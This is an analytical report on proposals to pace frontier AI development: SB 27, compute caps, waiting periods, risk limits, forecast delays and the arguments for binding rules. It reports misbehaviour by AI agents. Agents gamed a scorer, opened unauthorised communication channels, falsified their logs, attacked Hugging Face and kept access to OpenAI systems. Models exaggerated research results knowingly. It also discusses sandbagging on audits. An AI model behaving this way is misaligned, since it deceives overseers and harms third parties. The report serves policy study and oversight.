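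Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors do the same.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, a week after Amodei's essay, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. His announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, presents the bill as a way to make safety keep up with innovation.

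SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research and impose a waiting period before new models may do such research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the rate of progress, or a minimum share for safety research.

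Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass, and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they find serious gaps in it:

- Models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations are exempt from both limits. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new small model could be better at research than a large one from several months ago, and a company could use it immediately.
- Nobody has to verify companies' reports on their computing power until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.
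- Each company may choose how to measure its computing power, so it can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.
- Start-ups that the bill does not cover could do research with a large developer's newest model, and the results might find their way back to the developer.

Only the attorney general could enforce the limits. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for each violation and each day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. A company with billions in revenue might willingly pay $1 million a day to stay ahead, so whether the fine deters it depends largely on the percentage legislators choose.

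Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Another Californian bill, the much blunter SB 11, is part of a package that would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Limits on the speed of progress itself

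Caps and waiting periods restrict what goes into AI research. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) suggests that companies also limit how fast their AI capabilities improve. Each company would work out how quickly it could advance safely and promise not to go faster.

Davidson measures the pace of software progress by how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Davidson would consider an AI system very dangerous if it could triple that pace. For example, a company that used to halve its requirement every 12 months would then halve it every four months, and after a year would need only an eighth as much computing power for the same result.

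The warning would come earlier, at double the old pace. In the same example, the requirement would fall to an eighth in 18 months instead of three years. If AI was plausibly the reason, the company would pause unless it had strong protective measures, such as security that could keep out a foreign government and approval from an outside organisation for high-stakes decisions. If AI was very probably the reason, a year's progress in six months would be enough to trigger the pause. Companies would also test whether a model could do a range of AI research tasks on its own, because progress might accelerate too suddenly for a measure based on past months to detect in time.

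METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the company may be near this warning level. But the comparison is loose, because Davidson's baseline of 2020 to 2023 is earlier than METR's, and METR looked at benchmark scores, which also improve when a company buys more chips.

A company could easily abandon a speed limit that it had adopted voluntarily. Davidson would let a company exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, but every company may believe that its competitors are less cautious. A government could make the limit binding, but a company might then train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the models extra training on AI research tasks and checking the company's research for signs of cheating.

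### A maximum level of risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option would limit the danger directly. The government would require each company to admit several outside assessors, who would estimate how likely the company's work over a coming period was to lead to a catastrophe, such as an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same from company to company. A company whose average was above the limit would have to slow down or add safeguards.

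The assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a takeover. It could be as early as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as late as a billion deaths. The AI Futures Project prefers an early definition, because governments might lose the power to intervene long before a late one applied, but it admits that the early definitions are vague.

As an example, it proposes an average limit of about 1% a month for each company. Suppose three companies each run exactly that risk for 18 months. The chance of getting through one month at one company without a takeover is 0.99. Three companies over 18 months make 54 such company-months, so the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%. The total risk is:

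1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

This agrees with the AI Futures Project's figures. The project assumes that companies going at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. It puts the risk of takeover during that time at 75% without limits, and guesses that good regulation could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If the risk is the same in each of 54 company-months, a 40% total means 0.94% per company-month, which rounds to 1%, and a 75% total means about 2.5%.

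The total changes a great deal with the number of companies and the length of time:

| Companies | Months | Total risk at 1% per company per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% |
| 6 | 18 | 66% |

The third row shows a problem with the example. The transition would take eighteen months at full speed, but a limit that worked would probably slow it down. If it took 30 months, companies would have to stay below about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. A monthly limit could even encourage a company to hurry, since each extra month adds to the total but not to the figure the regulator checks. It would be safer to set a total for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, with less for each if new ones joined.

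The calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent. If all three used similar methods and would fail in the same circumstances, the total risk would be closer to the 17% for a single company. The AI Futures Project expects the risk to be lower in the early months and higher later, and would vary the monthly limit accordingly.

All these figures are extremely high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times as high, and the result could be human extinction instead of a plane crash. Aircraft engineers can support their figures with tests of individual parts and the records of millions of flights. People assessing the risk of AI takeover have no such record, so their 1%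 would be mostly judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the limit is high, but thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve when the technology is changing so fast.

### Why its authors would begin with cruder limits

The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk limit the best of its four options. A fixed share of computing power provides most of its extra time early, while models are relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

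A risk limit also rewards precautions other than going slowly. Suppose Larkspur catches its model trying to pass its hidden goals to its successor. Under the compute shares, Larkspur could keep using the model as long as its percentages were correct. Under a risk limit, the assessors would raise their estimate, and Larkspur would have to withdraw the model or find a convincing way to control it. Companies might even agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's estimate.

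A risk limit depends on good assessors, and companies would pressure them. Officials could also use the assessments to favour one company or punish another, and this would be hard to prove. Bribery would be possible under limits on compute shares too, but an outsider could establish whether a company had used 5% or 20% of its chips for research. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends starting with the simplest rules and moving towards a risk limit as the government learns how to run one.

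By November its researchers had become more sceptical. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. They might give dangerous models official approval, or hold development back for too long. For now, Westover would prefer to bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, to ban the use of any model made after January 2026 for such research, or to cap the computing power used for it.

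Westover also objects that blocking dangerous models at deployment comes too late, because a spy could steal the model or the recipe for it before then. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers only deployment. It is weaker against the August proposal, in which assessors would consider everything a company does, although the risks of theft are hard to include, according to the proposal. Both versions also face the measurement problem that Cotra raised about auditing, which METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest is real.

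Starting with the cruder limits therefore seems right. If a regulator sets a percentage too high or too low, people can see the effects and change it, whereas assessors who underestimate the chance of a takeover may not find out until it is too late to correct. Counting chips would be necessary in any case because, as Lifland notes, when assessors order a company to stop training, someone has to check that it has stopped in all its data centres.

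### The Institute for Progress's low-regret measures

The Institute for Progress would not impose any of these limits yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, so they look for preparations that would be worthwhile either way. They set five criteria. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
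- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

Among the AI Futures Project's options, the compute shares would push companies to offer existing AI to customers, but they would restrict all capability research, including harmless research. The nine-month rule comes closer to meeting the criteria above because it covers only automated research and would impose little burden if that research turns out to be slow. A risk limit targets serious harm most precisely, but it is the easiest of the three to misuse.

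The 23 measures cover seven areas: transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification, societal resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. The measure closest to a development limit is in risk management. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would publish guidelines setting out, among other things, how much risk from automated AI research is unacceptable and how much human oversight such research requires. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider the approach Fist and Khan favour, which is to shift staff and computing power to safer work. The guidelines would explain how to do this without ruining the company.

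Fist and colleagues would let CAISI set the thresholds, and it would face the same measurement problem as the AI Futures Project's assessors. The measurements could be less accurate under their plan, though, because crossing a threshold would start a discussion, not automatically stop a company's work. This also makes the plan weaker, since officials could talk for months while the research continued. To help CAISI notice danger sooner, they want it to have a budget of at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside AI companies.

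Several measures would make limits less necessary. For example, if AI tools had already found and fixed the flaws in widely used software, a model good at hacking could do less damage, and the government could let development go further before restricting it. Fist and colleagues also propose spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens. Both measures would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

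The verification measures would make limits easier to enforce, especially between countries that don't trust each other. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on ways to verify how others use their AI chips. Fist and colleagues want government and industry to form a consortium that would build test equipment and run competitions. In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. The organisers would award prizes to teams that broke an agreement undetected and to teams that caught others breaking one.

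Without such technology, they warn, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A government can tell whether a data centre is switched on even if it cannot tell what the centre is doing, so in an emergency it might be able to enforce only a complete shutdown.

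## How much time would the limits buy, and at what cost?

Most of the detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which also designed several of the limits. Its researchers expect the limits to delay AI progress by anything from a few days, for one postponed training run, to about a year, for a strict cap on research computing. They get these figures from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet slowed a frontier company enough to test it.

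### The forecast delays

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. A later milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work and could automate nearly all white-collar jobs. The delays below are forecasts measured against a baseline with no deliberate slowdown.

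| Limit | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| One model's pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| New models wait 14 days before doing AI research | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones |
| Capability research gets at most 15% of computing power | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", the rapid progress that would follow once AI does AI research |

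The cap figure is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean. The other figures are Lifland's median estimates, each from a wide range of possible outcomes. The estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. California's SB 27 would begin in April, and Lifland and colleagues think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so.

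The baseline is at least as uncertain as the delays. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but by December his median date was May 2027. His forecast moved by about a year and a half in four months, more than any delay in the table.

A single assumption can move the baseline just as far. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the project's model to treat two research skills separately. The first is predicting which small experiments will work at full scale, which AI can learn fairly easily because the results soon come in. The second, judging whether a higher score reflects a better model, is harder to learn. If AI improves equally quickly at both, it outperforms top experts in June 2027 in the adapted model. If it improves six times more slowly at the harder skill, the date is February 2029.

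The effect of a cap also depends on how much research needs chips as well as researchers. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers will also give them more chips for experiments. After counting those chips separately, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half. The analysis uses this formula:

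software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, cuts its research chips from 64,000 to 15,000 but keeps the same labour. Progress would fall to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its old speed. A year's progress would then take almost two years, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. With 4,650 chips, progress would still run at about 31% of its old speed. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because Larkspur's AI researchers run on the same chips and its training runs need them too.

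*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if computing grew half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. If that length now doubled every four months, it would double every eight instead. This result assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, which is the possibility that worries the AI Futures Project.

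### Why some limits slow early progress and others late progress

In August the AI Futures Project modelled its 70% customer share and 25% safety share, starting when AI could fully automate software engineering. It compared them with its nine-month rule for models that do AI research. The shares slowed progress more than the rule did at lower levels of capability, but less at higher ones.

Suppose, to simplify, that four equal steps in capability would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months at full speed, because each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. If limiting research to a fixed share of computing makes every step take three times as long, the steps take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. The limit adds 30 months in total, but 16 of them come in the first step and only 2 in the last, when the systems are most dangerous.

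The nine-month rule has little effect during the first step, when people still do much of the research and an older model is nearly as useful as a new one. By the last step, AI does almost all the research. At full speed, the last three steps together would take less than nine months, so the company would have to do its research with AI models far weaker than its best.

Lifland's estimates for shorter waits fit this pattern. A 14-day wait would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks in total, and add another two weeks between that milestone and the next.

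*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours using both limits if politically feasible, since a cap works immediately and a deployment lag works better later. It rates a cap alone as similarly good to or slightly better than a lag alone, but considers the difference so small that campaigners should back whichever is easier to pass.

The AI Futures Project expects that starting a limit earlier would lengthen the period before AI automates software engineering more than it would lengthen the period of faster progress afterwards. In August, its members disagreed about whether aggressive limits were already worthwhile, but they all wanted to try moderate ones for practice.

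### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to work such as alignment. The same announcement introduced the 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

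*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose sales and prestige if a rival releases a better model first, even if the pause barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

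The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and AI agents can still run experiments, find better algorithms and improve existing models. When pretraining starts in January, they can apply what they have learned to the new model.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use about 10% of a company's research computing. Losing that 10% for 42 days is like losing all research computing for about four days. The loss is smaller if the company uses the spare chips for other research. Lifland thinks the model's figure of two to three days is slightly too low. That figure covers only the pretraining delay, and moving 100 researchers away from capabilities work might slow Anthropic more.

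The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, because it would apply to one new model after another.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training regardless. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. Audited records of how the company used its chips before and after November would be better evidence.

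The delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to secure its model weights, since someone could otherwise steal the new model as soon as it was trained. Lifland's estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, and a company can become safer in six weeks without delaying those capabilities much.

### How the extra time could disappear

A company that knows when a limit will begin can prepare for it. Generating training data takes a lot of computing, so Larkspur could produce a large stock in advance and then use its small research share only for training. The AI Futures Project considers such stockpiling one of the biggest weaknesses of even a complete halt to training. SB 27 sets its start date months ahead, which would leave time to stockpile.

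Efficiency gains are harder to prevent. Suppose Larkspur doubles its chips every year and better software triples what each chip can achieve. Its research capacity, now 4,650 chips, would after 18 months equal about 68,000 of today's chips, which is more than it used before the limit. The limit would slow the search for better software, so capacity would probably grow more slowly than in this example. But a shortage of chips would give researchers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, including some they neglect while chips are plentiful.

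Regulators could respond by cutting the share if they know how capable the models are. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking capability with a combined index of benchmark scores, including some private tests that companies cannot train for. If a company still made its models underperform on these tests, regulators would see little progress and might leave the share too high. Auditors can also mismeasure the computing itself. Larsen and Dean think robust auditing could keep that error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, but that their basic reporting method could not withstand such attempts.

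The time gained could also be lost when a limit ends and companies use the overhang of algorithms and chips that built up under it. If the government repealed the 70% rule, Larkspur could almost immediately move most of the 65,100 chips serving its customers back to research and apply every algorithm it had discovered while the rule was in force.

The size of the jump would depend on how progress works. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two possibilities. After a six-month pause, companies might progress rapidly until they caught up to where they would have been, or they might resume at their old speed and stay six months behind. AI Impacts expects something in between, because companies learn from each training run and use the resulting models to earn money, attract staff and speed up research. A company that skipped those steps could not make up for all of them just by buying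 chips.

Overhang is a stronger objection to short pauses than to long, gradual limits. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that time is most valuable shortly before models become dangerous, when researchers can study the problem most closely. A pause that ends before then only postpones that period. If capabilities jump during that period, researchers get less time than they would have had without a pause.

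The essay instead recommends limits that last through the dangerous period and loosen gradually. That reduces the jump, but the limits would still be hard to maintain because, as chips and algorithms improve, more companies can afford to exceed them and each gains more by doing so. AI Impacts also warns that a government might repeal a limit suddenly, perhaps after a court ruling or a foreign breakthrough, so lawmakers should decide in advance what will replace it.

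### What the limits would cost

A limit on research need not reduce revenue at first. If Larkspur sold 2.6 times as much service to meet the 70% rule, it could cut its prices by up to 62% without losing revenue. Customers would benefit from cheaper AI, though Larkspur might still lose money on electricity and chips it had bought for research.

The larger financial risk is that investors, who are paying for future models, might withdraw. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or progress. This is a serious objection to stopping development completely, but a less convincing one to a cap that lets companies keep selling and improving their models. A strict cap lasting several years could also scare investors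 away, though nobody has measured how strict it would have to be.

According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a tax on research computing would make the cost to companies more predictable, and the most valuable research could continue if a company was willing to pay for it. But officials could not be sure how much the tax would slow research, and its effect would fade as companies became willing to pay more. The essay therefore combines a tax that rises with the amount of research computing and a hard cap on that amount.

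Delay can also harm patients. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If a limit postponed such cures by a year, some people would die waiting for them. Amodei still favours slowing down. Limits that move chips to customers could bring some benefits sooner, since hospitals and laboratories could use more of the AI that already exists.

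Gan's economic model compares these costs by counting the services customers lose. Taking chips from customers for safety research reduces their service now, while taking chips from capability research delays better models. The more customers would gain from those models, the stronger the case for taking the chips from customers. In Gan's model, taking them from customers cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, but this result, like Gan's others, depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk.

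Companies that a limit does not cover would gain ground on those it does. Anthropic's rivals can keep training while it waits, and SB 27's cap would not cover smaller developers. How much ground the covered companies lose depends on how quickly they can get back to where they would have been without the limit, which is also the uncertainty behind overhang. If they recover quickly, they keep most of their lead but the public faces a sudden jump in capabilities, whereas resuming at their old speed avoids the jump but makes the lost time permanent. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and concludes that limits in the United States alone could gain at most about a year.

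## Do the arguments for binding rules hold up?

Limits would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI, so supporters of limits have to show that going at full speed would be worse. They rely mainly on four arguments: AI is speeding up AI research faster than safety work can keep up, misaligned agents have already attacked outsiders, competition stops any one company from slowing down alone, and the public lacks the information to judge the danger. The fourth argument supports disclosure more than limits. The third supports limits only if the first or second is sound, because competition to build AI needs restraining only if the AI is dangerous.

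### Is AI research outrunning safety research?

The first argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems are doing more and more AI research, so capabilities are improving faster.
2. Safety research is not speeding up as much.
3. More capable models can do more damage when their safeguards fail.
4. Governments should therefore hold capabilities back until safety research catches up.

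The companies' own figures support the first premise. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those writing the software that runs finished models.

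At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the code run three times as fast, and in April 2026 a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

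Claude did less well when it had to exercise judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's next step 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. The benchmark was a recently published human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how slowly it trained. Fable 5's method didn't improve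 performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their written reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still could not fully match it. In a separate research test run by the AI company Prime Intellect, no model produced a fundamentally new method either.

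The companies' figures and Epoch's result are compatible, because they mostly concern different skills. Agents are now good at well-defined tasks that can be scored. The Decoder reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of a smaller model's training from a fairly loose prompt. Anthropic argues that this sort of work drives most progress, since big new ideas arrive years apart. Epoch's test counts somewhat against that view, because the method it used came from one good paper and wasn't a historic breakthrough. But the test covered only one method, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

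The exaggerated results affect the speed of research because somebody has to check them. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take the researcher three hours to do and half an hour to check. At OpenAI's October success rate, the researcher spends 5 hours checking and about 16 redoing the failures, for a total of about 21 hours instead of 30. At the March rate, the total is 28 hours, so the agents save almost no time. If each check took an hour and a half, they would save no time even at the October rate. Real researchers probably do better than this because they can correct an agent midway instead of starting again, but the time saved depends heavily on how far they can trust the work.

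It is also unclear whether models overall are improving faster. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Its rise had sped up earlier in 2024, a change Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Fist and Khan found no further speedup in the index as of August 2026, although Anthropic's data on its newest models suggested one. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but with a wide margin of error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains on METR's newest tests of the skills that AI research needs, but these skills are also getting harder to measure.

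Almost nobody has measured the second premise, about safety research. The best reply to it is that AI can speed up safety work too. In an Anthropic experiment, two researchers spent a week on an open safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% of it, for about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Much safety research has no such score. A benchmark will expose an agent that exaggerates how well its new training method works, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would betray its users next year.

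OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) concedes that the company "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". METR also based its reassurance about Anthropic's models more on their limited capabilities than on their safeguards. So the argument is fairly strong, but it supports a limit that takes effect as AI takes over research, such as a waiting period, more than it supports a cap on all capability research today.

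### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best evidence for the second argument. The argument's premises are that AI agents already pursue goals nobody gave them and do so at other people's expense, that the damage has been small only because the agents' abilities were limited, and that those abilities will grow before developers learn to prevent such behaviour. If all three are true, governments have good reason to slow development down.

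METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test in which some tasks were mistakenly impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

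The agents were trying to get the test's automatic scorer to pass them. Within hours they had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, and METR believes it would have worked. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read their records to check how they got the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

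The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, and about 700 agents took part. Early accounts described it as an attempt to steal answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's unreleased prototype accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for roughly 5%.

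The agents also researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the scorer, which matters because only one of the four kinds of incident that California requires companies to report, a model's deception of its developer, could plausibly have covered this attack. Greenblatt's finding somewhat supports the state's view that OpenAI did not have to report it.

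METR's account has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept their hold on some of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not study either episode. They also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or repairs were effective.

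A sceptic can reply that this was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave its agents broken tasks and a badly isolated workspace, and it can fix both without slowing down. This is a strong objection. A cap on research computing would not have prevented the attack, because the prototype already existed, but a rule requiring secure test environments might have.

But the problem extends beyond one company's mistakes. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have reported similar, less serious incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Better isolation also doesn't change what the agents had learned to do, which was to pursue a passing score so single-mindedly that hundreds of them attacked an uninvolved third party to get it. Nobody yet knows how to train that behavior out reliably.

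The first premise therefore has strong support, but the other two are forecasts. Amodei expects a similar swarm to be capable of catastrophic damage within a year, but the July agents did little lasting harm and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. For now, the incident is stronger evidence for binding security standards, compulsory reporting of near misses and a power to halt training after a serious escape than for a general limit on the pace of AI development.

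### Can one company slow down alone?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom on safety. According to this third argument, a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals, and the world is no safer because the rivals reach the same dangerous point anyway, so only a rule that binds all of them would work. Anthropic likewise says that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is".

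A small example shows what the argument assumes. Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, has one rival, and each company can either race or pace itself. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for Larkspur.

| | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur paces itself | 3 | 1 |
| Larkspur races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, Larkspur gains a point by racing. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if neither raced. A binding rule against racing would make both better off.

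Now suppose Larkspur's payoff for racing while its rival is careful drops from 4 to 2, because customers prefer the safer company or Larkspur's own managers fear a disaster. Larkspur would then rather be careful, as long as it is confident that its rival is being careful too. In that case, the companies need a way to check on each other more than they need fines.

Several companies say they are in the second situation. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called both for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Companies can make such statements without meaning them, and even sincere companies may hesitate to make a deal. Felstead points out that fear of antitrust law, which forbids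 some agreements between competitors, may deter them from cooperating on safety. If a law required every company to slow down, they wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

Companies' actions, which are better evidence than their statements, show that competition does not make all restraint impossible. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

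All three were short, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop a company from using it for research. And when OpenAI restricted its most capable models in August, its researchers found other uses for the chips. OpenAI reports that computing for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

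Companies also had private reasons to hold back. A model that deceives its users can damage its developer's reputation, so OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra out of self-interest. The race argument is about restraint that benefits the public but makes the company lose its lead, and no frontier company has yet held back in that way for more than a few weeks. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Competition allows short delays to fix a particular model, but there is no sign that it allows long ones. The argument also does not show that an American rule would restrain developers abroad.

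### What the public cannot see

The fourth argument is that the public should have a say in the pace of AI development because it affects everyone. People cannot judge the risks without evidence, but the companies hold most of that evidence and choose what to release. The law should therefore make them disclose it.

*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that before METR published its investigation, people thought one or two agents had carried out the attack. METR was able to correct this only because OpenAI invited outsiders in. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

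METR (2026) had worked under tighter conditions in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. The test also shows why the public may need more than a headline figure. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and its measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

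Even if companies already publish a great deal, they can stop issuing voluntary reports whenever they like. OpenAI's September report was voluntary and included some unflattering admissions, but OpenAI itself says the law should require companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. The charge of transparency washing is a more serious objection, but it applies only to weak disclosure rules. The argument for mandatory disclosure has the best support of the four, and several of the people who most distrust limits accept it.

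### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but businesses have to build products around it, and people have to reorganise their work and learn where the products fail. This delay gives society time to adapt and write rules for particular uses.

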